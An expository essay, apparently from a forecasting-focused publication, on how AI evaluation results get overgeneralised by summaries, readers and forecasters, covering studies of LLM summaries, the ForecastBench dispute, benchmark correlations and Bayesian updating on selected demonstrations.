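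A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. A reader would need similar details, such as the number of attempts or the tools the model had, to interpret an AI result.

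Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 drew a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts did so much more often.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request for a summary | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
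| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and, across all those tested, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made the models more likely to produce them, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

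They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the share of broad conclusions from 20% to 40%. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), and a sample of 100 abstracts is too small to treat it as zero.

People can summarise research without broadening it this much. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same 100 full-length articles for a professional newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. But the experts were writing for doctors, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

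The measure is also strict enough that changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" counts as broadening, though few readers would draw a different conclusion from it. The change of tense matters more for AI, because models change much faster than the effects of surgery. If "GPT-4 failed the test" becomes "AI fails the test", the new claim may be false within months even though the original remains true.

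All the models in that study are now old, but newer ones also alter claims. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how certain a text sounds, which can change even if its scope does not. They gave five small or openly available models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku, 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. When models paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed the expressed certainty 38% to 64% of the time. When they rewrote the finding in the style of *The New York Times*, they changed it 44% to 75% of the time. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

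In the medical texts, repeated paraphrasing increased certainty further. Claude 4.5 Haiku had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A claim that passes through several AI summaries may therefore be stated with more certainty at each stage, but this does not always happen.

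Belem and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which of two texts sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average of 129 human judges better than a typical individual judge's did. But the human judges often disagreed with one another, so the percentages are approximate.

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which tested six leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted, and asked the models whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search earlier papers but not the one that answered the question. They often said that an earlier paper had answered the question completely, or in all but one important respect, but 34 of these 43 claims were wrong.

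OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model could predict what personal information someone would share in a conversation from a handful of their past decisions. It replied that researchers had studied this "substantially" and cited a paper on privacy decisions. That paper had tested other settings and used much more of each person's history, but the reply left out these conditions and treated the result as general.

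The models could usually recognise the mistake. When Zyskind asked them to check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. So the conditions were lost when the models wrote an ordinary answer. This suggests that readers can protect themselves by asking, in a new conversation after getting a summary, exactly what the paper tested and how that differs from the claim. Zyskind automated something similar by building each answer from the model's separate judgments. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of answers that plainly said an open question was open rose from 8% to 95%.

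The figure of 34 out of 43 covers only claims that an earlier paper nearly matched a new question, so it is not a general error rate for AI summaries. Close matches are rare for genuinely new questions.

### The ForecastBench dispute

A 2026 dispute about AI forecasting shows how a summary can include a condition that has little effect on its message. ForecastBench scores AI systems on predicting events and compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the benchmark, collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has used statistical adjustments to compare them with AI predictions on later questions.

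In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, participants estimated when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes FRI's blog summary, which began with the statement that people expected AI to "surpass top human forecasters within the next few years", although the survey had asked only about one score on one benchmark.

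The summary left out a passage from the full report saying that many participants thought AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, and worse on geopolitics. Others thought the test favoured AI because the human score was fixed in 2024 while AI developers could keep trying. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The systems answer many of the same questions, so their chances are not independent, but repeated attempts still make a lucky pass more likely.

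Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its complaint is only partly fair. The summary added that people disagreed about the achievement's significance, and it named the benchmark in the next sentence. A careful reader could have worked out what the survey had asked. But someone who read only the opening, or repeated it in a briefing, would have taken it for a much broader forecast than the participants had made.

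In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced its results in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The title includes the benchmark's name and the word "likely", and the post ends with a list of caveats. But according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, FRI's post on X said that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", without naming the benchmark in that sentence.

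That phrase can itself mislead, because it means only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. A test with few questions might fail to distinguish an excellent forecaster from a mediocre one. FRI explained this in a footnote and wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. These conditions restricted the human side of the comparison. Good Judgment added that AI systems might be copying the prediction-market prices in some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown, though this does not establish that newer systems do the same.

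Later results weakened some of the objections. In its first article, Good Judgment had pointed out that superforecasters were far ahead on questions from prediction markets, which tend to require more judgment. By July, one AI system ranked above them on those questions too. A comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoided the problem of the old human score by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions between May and August 2026. Ben Wilson reported in December that it had ended in a statistical tie. Good Judgment was right that FRI's wording went beyond the evidence, but by the end of the year AI was probably no longer well behind.

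### What readers infer for themselves

Readers who know every test condition still have to decide what the result implies about other tasks. Brooks argued that people assume a machine has the competence they would expect of a person with the same result. Several experiments have since measured how people make this inference.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question and asked for a revised estimate. They call the rule by which people revise their estimates the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

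When two questions were chosen at random, seeing the answer to one usually did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers had to search for pairs where it did. Those changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them from the text of the questions.

People's inferences about a model matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. A user who understands the first model gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with everything, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a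 mistake loses two, the first model scores 100 and the second scores zero, although the second can do everything the first can.

Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to estimate how real models would perform on the questions people would give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones because people were too confident about what else those models could do. This result depends on predicted choices, since the participants did not assign work to the models. The models are also several generations old, and people have had time to learn where chatbots fail.

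*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared people's expectations of AI with their expectations of other people. In January 2023, 203 American participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners on each topic.

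A third of the participants never learned how anyone had scored. They expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they had, and an AI to get 3.0 more. The rest saw the real scores after every set and adjusted their expectations, mostly within the first four to six sets. At the end, they still expected the more accurate AI systems to get about 0.6 more questions right than people who had performed about equally well. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than a person's.

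People expected too much of the systems in the experiment, though current models would probably beat almost everyone at trivia. They also expected the systems to perform evenly across subjects, which is still wrong because current models' abilities are so uneven. Someone who expects even performance will take a high score in one subject as evidence about all the others.

The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied a related habit of assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants treated an AI's success on a task that people find hard, or its failure on one that people find easy, as especially informative about its overall ability. This is sensible when judging a person, since someone who can solve difficult equations can nearly always add. With an AI, it can lead people to use a system that will fail or reject one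 that would help.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, people lost more trust in the chatbot after those that were less like what a person would have said. Judging AI by human standards can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system. They may overestimate its everyday reasoning because it won an olympiad medal, or underestimate its advanced mathematics because it miscounted letters.

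The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised a different kind of inference, about the future, which he called the first-step fallacy. It assumes that an early success lies on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it could never get there by climbing taller trees.

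In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell described four fallacies, the first of which is to treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general AI. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as such steps. Mitchell argued that these claims overlook machines' lack of common sense, which is an obstacle to more general AI.

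Deep Blue's specialised chess search did not develop into a general system, and Watson's success on a quiz show did not lead to the medical adviser that IBM had hoped for. But developers extended the approach behind GPT-3, and within a few years its successors had passed the bar exam and earned a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. The fallacy is a good reason to ask how a method would get from the demonstration to the larger goal, but it isn't evidence that the method will fail.

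### Old models and general conclusions

When a summary replaces the name of a system with "AI", it makes the result sound broader, whether that result is a success ("AlphaStar won" becomes "AI wins") or a failure ("GPT-4o mini failed" becomes "AI fails"). Readers may then apply the failure to much stronger models.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class, not only about the models tested. Such claims became more common over the period.

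In one invented but plausible example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical cases, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either could reasonably decide that no current model is worth trying, even though the researchers ran the test properly and reported the score correctly. The Oxford medical study's website makes a similar generalization.

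Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models lagged using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. They compared the models in each paper with the best publicly available model at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

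The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, which would make the tested models look more outdated than they were, or researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model.

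Weak elicitation can hide ability even in a recent model, and papers often omit the details readers need to spot the problem. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on or off.

Several small handicaps could add up to a large loss. If nine settings each independently reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would retain 63% of its performance (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). At 10% each, it would retain 39%. Using published comparisons, Gringras and Salahshoor construct an example in which only about 12% remains. They acknowledge that the handicaps are not independent and that some of the comparisons also change the model. The supposed effect of tools, for instance, comes from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The 12% illustrates how losses can accumulate but does not measure how much ability academic papers miss.

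The audit also does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong for current models, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests. Some weaknesses persist, such as ChatGPT's in judging medical urgency, while others disappear quickly, such as the image-labelling programs' inability to answer questions about a Frisbee. A reader who finds an old failure in an abstract has to look for a test of a current model to know whether the failure persists.

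## How far should one restricted result move a forecast?

A reader who knows every condition of a test, and knows that the system is current, still has to decide how much to change a forecast. Probability theory supplies a standard. Express the forecast as odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the result should not move the forecast, however impressive it looks.

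### Hidden attempts

Suppose a robot is either reliable and folds a shirt correctly 90% of the time, or unreliable and does so 20% of the time. A forecaster gives it a 20% chance of being reliable, which is odds of 0.25. The company then announces that it will film one attempt and publish it whatever happens, and the robot succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the odds rise to 1.125 and the probability to 53%.

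Suppose the company filmed ten attempts and published one success. A reliable robot would almost certainly fold at least one shirt in ten attempts, but an unreliable one would also do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.12, and the probability that the robot is reliable rises only from 20% to 22%.

| Attempts behind the published success | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the robot is reliable |
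|---|---|---|
| One, announced in advance | 4.5 | 53% |
| Best of two | 2.75 | 41% |
| Best of three | 2.05 | 34% |
| Best of five | 1.49 | 27% |
| Best of ten | 1.12 | 22% |

The footage could be identical in every row, and viewers seldom know which row applies, so they have to allow for several. If one attempt and ten attempts seem equally likely, the company would have a 95% chance of getting a success to publish with a reliable robot and a 55% chance with an unreliable one. The ratio of those chances is about 1.74, which gives a 30% probability that the robot is reliable.

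Developers can select benchmark scores in the same way, by trying many prompts and settings and publishing the best result. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) calculates how much higher a score readers should then require. If scores differ between settings only by chance, the best of 100 independent tries is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that even someone who reports results on half the datasets tested can falsely claim an improvement by choosing which half.

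These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts often are not. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, stress that AI models' errors are systematic and depend on wording, settings and context. For example, a robot might fail whenever a sleeve is trapped under the shirt. If the company lays the shirt out the same way every time, ten attempts provide little more information than one, and a success picked from the ten loses less of its value as evidence than it would if the attempts were independent.

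Hidden attempts matter much less for the claim that the robot can fold a shirt at all, because one genuine success shows that it can, however many times it failed before. So the same clip can justify a large change to one forecast and almost none to another.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If viewers of robot videos do the same, they will read too much into a hand-picked clip and too little into a successful demonstration that was announced in advance.

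### From one table to other tables

So far the claim has concerned one shirt on one table. To include other tables, we can split the forecaster's 20% into a 5% chance that the robot is reliable on any table and a 15% chance that it is reliable only on the company's table. A robot that is reliable only on the company's table succeeds 20% of the time on others, the same as an unreliable robot.

| Evidence, all announced in advance | Probability that the robot is reliable on any table |
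|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One success on the company's table | 13% |
| Two successes on the company's table | 21% |
| Any number of successes on the company's table | never above 25% |
| One success on the company's table and one on a stranger's | 41% |

The limit is 25% because both kinds of reliable robot do equally well on the company's table. Successes there rule out the unreliable robot, but the likelihood ratio between the other two is always 1, so their odds stay at 5 to 15.

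Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, bases an argument about AI evaluation on a problem raised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green. It also fits the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a high score on legal questions that come with the relevant texts fits both "reasons well about law" and "answers legal questions when given the relevant texts". The two descriptions differ only for cases outside the test, so more questions of the same kind cannot show which is right. Reynolds calls extending a description from observed to unobserved cases a projection, and uses "projectibility" for whether the evidence warrants it.

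A forecast about useful work usually depends on several projections. When a model scores well, people expect a product built on it to do well, then expect the product's work to be good after a person has checked it, and finally expect savings. The system, tasks, conditions, measure of success or period may change at each step. Reynolds argues that each step needs its own support, and that even two well-supported steps may not support a conclusion when combined.

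In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research tool's memos. Both figures could be correct and many of the checked memos could still be defective, because neither study measures how often the tool misses an important case. If it missed one in 20% of its searches, one memo in five would be defective.

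Combining results from separate studies can also produce a wrong forecast even when the studies cover the same systems and tasks. Suppose two systems draft 100 memos each. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts and the other produces 40. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. A forecaster who applied that rate to each system would expect the lawyers to miss one defective memo from the better system and four from the worse one. But the better system may mostly omit cases, which is hard to notice, while the other mostly invents them, which is easy to check. If the lawyers caught all 40 of the worse system's defective drafts and only five of the better system's, all five that they missed would come from the better system.

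Reynolds's argument concerns when evidence is good enough to justify a use, and the framework has not yet been tested against real outcomes. A forecaster has the somewhat different job of estimating how likely an untested step is to hold, preferably from how often similar steps have held before.

### What language models' scores have in common

For language models, there is plenty of evidence about how well results on one benchmark predict results on another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68), such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same subject (0.79).

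Researchers also look for the single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, that explains the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor explains about half of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66%, and adds that the figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%. These shares depend on the models, tests and statistical method, so they don't show that abilities are more closely correlated in language models than in people.

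A narrow result is much better evidence about a language model than about a game agent. AlphaGo's victories gave no reason to expect it to write a program or answer a question about law, because it had no way to attempt either. If a language model does unexpectedly well on a mathematics benchmark, a forecaster should usually expect more from it in coding too. As a rough guide, if scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average on one should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the other. That leaves nearly half of the variance in the second score unexplained (1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.47).

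Epoch AI uses this regularity to publish curves that convert a model's place on its overall index into an expected score on each benchmark. Forecasters can use that score as a starting estimate for a benchmark the model has not been tested on.

But the common factor may partly reflect the choice of models. As Epoch AI acknowledges, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and this raises the correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in one large collection of scores appeared to stand in for model size. The factor is therefore more useful for predicting how a new generation will compare with an old one than for choosing between two similar models released in the same month.

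Why the common factor exists also matters. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on every ability customers want. Both would produce similar tables of scores. If the deep explanation is right, a surprising success in mathematics should raise forecasts even for tasks no developer has worked on, whereas if the contingent one is right, it should raise them mainly for tasks developers also have reason to train for.

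Epoch AI finds slight support for the contingent explanation in a second, much weaker factor, nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were better at working as agents than expected from their overall level, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that matched Anthropic's apparent priorities. The strength of the common factor may also change. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer calls the results preliminary, and four models are far too few to establish a decline.

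All this evidence comes from benchmarks, so it supports using results on one benchmark to predict results on another, but not to predict how a model will do with a patient who leaves out half their symptoms.

### Why reliability needs its own forecast

The common factor concerns average scores, but a system can raise its average without becoming more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues measured a small overall gain in reliability as accuracy rose. The gain was moderate in simulated customer service and barely visible in general assistance, where the tasks are more open-ended.

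Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Recent models broke fewer of the customer-service rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. They gained little in consistency, and many still did worse when someone reworded an instruction, although they coped well with technical faults. On general assistance tasks, they got no better at telling their own successes from their failures. If an agent claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly, but its user can't tell which results to check.

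Errors in a test can make agents look less reliable than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks, the agents' confidence looked like a noticeably better guide to whether their answers were correct, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

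Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. So when benchmark accuracy jumps, a forecaster has more reason to raise the probability that people will use the system with supervision than that they will leave it unattended.

### How fast restrictions fall

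Most forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, so a forecaster also has to estimate how long the restrictions will last. The demonstration may contain little information about that.

After one success on the company's table, the forecaster gave a 13% chance that the robot was already reliable on any table. To forecast whether the company will have such a robot within two years, the forecaster also needs to estimate how long the company would take if it does not have one yet. If the chance of success is the same every month and the median wait is *m* years, the chance of success within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). With a median of one year, the chance of success within two years is 75%, and the overall forecast is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.75, or 78%. With a median of ten years, the chance is 13% and the forecast is 24%. Two people who agree about what the video showed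 could therefore differ by 54 percentage points because they expect different waits.

Some restrictions are lifted quickly, while others are never lifted. OpenAI Five gained wards and Roshan in about a month, and the olympiad systems no longer needed human translators after a year, but OpenAI retired OpenAI Five without extending it to the full pool of heroes. A handful of famous cases is too few to give a reliable average, so a forecaster has to look at the particular restriction and ask whether anyone is working to remove it. Whether anyone is doing that work matters a great deal if the contingent explanation is right, because on that view, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

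A second demonstration can provide stronger evidence about the speed of progress than the first. If the company demonstrates a robot that works on any table within a year of the first result, the likelihood ratio is about 7.5 in favour of the faster rate, because that outcome had a 50% chance under the one-year median and a 7% chance under the ten-year median. The ratio for the original success was 4.5. If a year passes without such a robot, the ratio is only about 1.9 in favour of the slower rate, so a year without one is weak evidence that a restriction will last.

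Different restrictions on the same system can also disappear at different speeds. Krakauer notes that language models now reach the top of a benchmark within months, while Rabanser and colleagues found little gain in consistency over two years. A forecaster who used the speed of benchmark progress to predict when agents will be dependable would probably predict too early a date.

### Testing a series of forecasts

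People will often disagree about the right likelihood ratio for a demonstration. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that doesn't require one, only a forecaster's successive probabilities for a yes-or-no question.

Movement here means the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty means *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster whose forecast is *p* cannot expect the next one, *q*, to be higher or lower on average, because *p* should already include any change the forecaster expects. The average of *q* is therefore *p*, so the average squared change, (*q* − *p*)², equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty, from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*², is the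 same amount.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses, which could equally be two tests that a robot has an even chance of passing each time. The forecaster starts with a 25% chance that the robot will pass both. The forecast rises to 50% when the robot passes the first test and drops to zero when it fails the second. Movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

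This forecaster moved two-thirds more than expected but made no mistake. The movement would also have been 5/16 if the robot had passed both tests, and 1/16 if it had failed the first, whatever happened in the second. Averaged over the four equally likely outcomes, movement is exactly 3/16. The movement on a single path mostly reflects which outcome occurred.

A single forecast must therefore move an extraordinary amount before it shows that the forecaster is irrational. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement above 2.69 rejects rationality with 95% confidence. A forecast that kept swinging between 30% and 70% would have to make about 17 such moves to pass that threshold. No single path of very small changes can prove that a forecaster is too sluggish. The test works much better on many questions together, and Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when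 total movement is at least 3. They applied it to thousands of geopolitical forecasters and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much.

A forecaster can also pass the test without learning anything from demonstrations. Someone who gives each question in a set a 20% chance, changes no forecast until the answers arrive, and sees a fifth of them turn out true will show exactly the right amount of movement. The test does not apply to an expected date, such as the year robots will do the laundry, because any sequence of revisions to a date could be rational given suitable beliefs. To use the test, forecasters have to give the probability that the event will happen by a fixed year.

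## Do forecasters over-update or under-update?

Since 2021, forecasters have usually predicted lower benchmark scores than AI systems went on to achieve. They may be under-updating, meaning that they change their forecasts less than new evidence warrants. They could also have started with estimates that were too low and then responded sensibly to every new result.

Suppose a forecaster gives robots a 5% chance of folding laundry in ordinary homes by 2028. A video of a robot folding a shirt justifies raising that to 8%, but the forecaster raises it to 20%. If robots start folding laundry in homes in 2027, both forecasts will look too low, even though the forecaster over-updated by raising the probability more than the video justified.

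To tell over-updating from under-updating, researchers would need forecasts from the same people shortly before and after a demonstration, and an estimate of how much the demonstration should have changed those forecasts. They would also need many such cases, because a single outcome is poor evidence of whether a probability was right. Most records contain only one forecast per person and the eventual result.

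In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI systems had passed particular tests. When they assumed that the systems had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, and most of the disagreement disappeared.

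Both groups thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, since many already expected such scores by 2027. That reasoning is sound, because if a forecaster gave a result a 90% chance, seeing it happen can't justify raising any other forecast by more than a ninth, for example from 18% to 20%. But the participants were reacting to written descriptions of hypothetical results, and they might respond differently to a product launch that gets heavy news coverage.

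### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two new benchmarks. MATH contains problems from American high-school competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower.

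In 2022 Steinhardt forecast the scores for the following July and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. These are only two results from one person, but they suggest that a forecaster can correct quickly after a large surprise.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

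| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the four errors are not independent, and a forecaster who misjudged that pace would have been surprised each time.

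Participants may also have underestimated progress because they expected developers to spend little, even if they read every published result correctly. Planned Obsolescence notes that they expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, while the blog's own forecast was that one would pass $1 billion by 2025.

Participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The superforecasters were more accurate on both questions because they expected less change, but the same tendency made their AI forecasts less accurate. Across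 all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

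Experts have also erred in both directions within AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning experts about future milestones in 2016 and again in 2022. After the first survey, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the experts had expected, and language and programming advanced faster. In the second survey, a few months before ChatGPT's release, the experts thought AI would take years to be able to write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. A forecaster who concluded from language models that AI always advances faster than experts expect might therefore overestimate progress in robotics.

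### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP asks the same people some questions more than once, and several of its short-term forecasts have already proved too low.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The experts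 were clearly too cautious, but the gap between their 2026 forecast and the result was about three problems, a smaller surprise than "a five-year forecast came true within weeks" suggests.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

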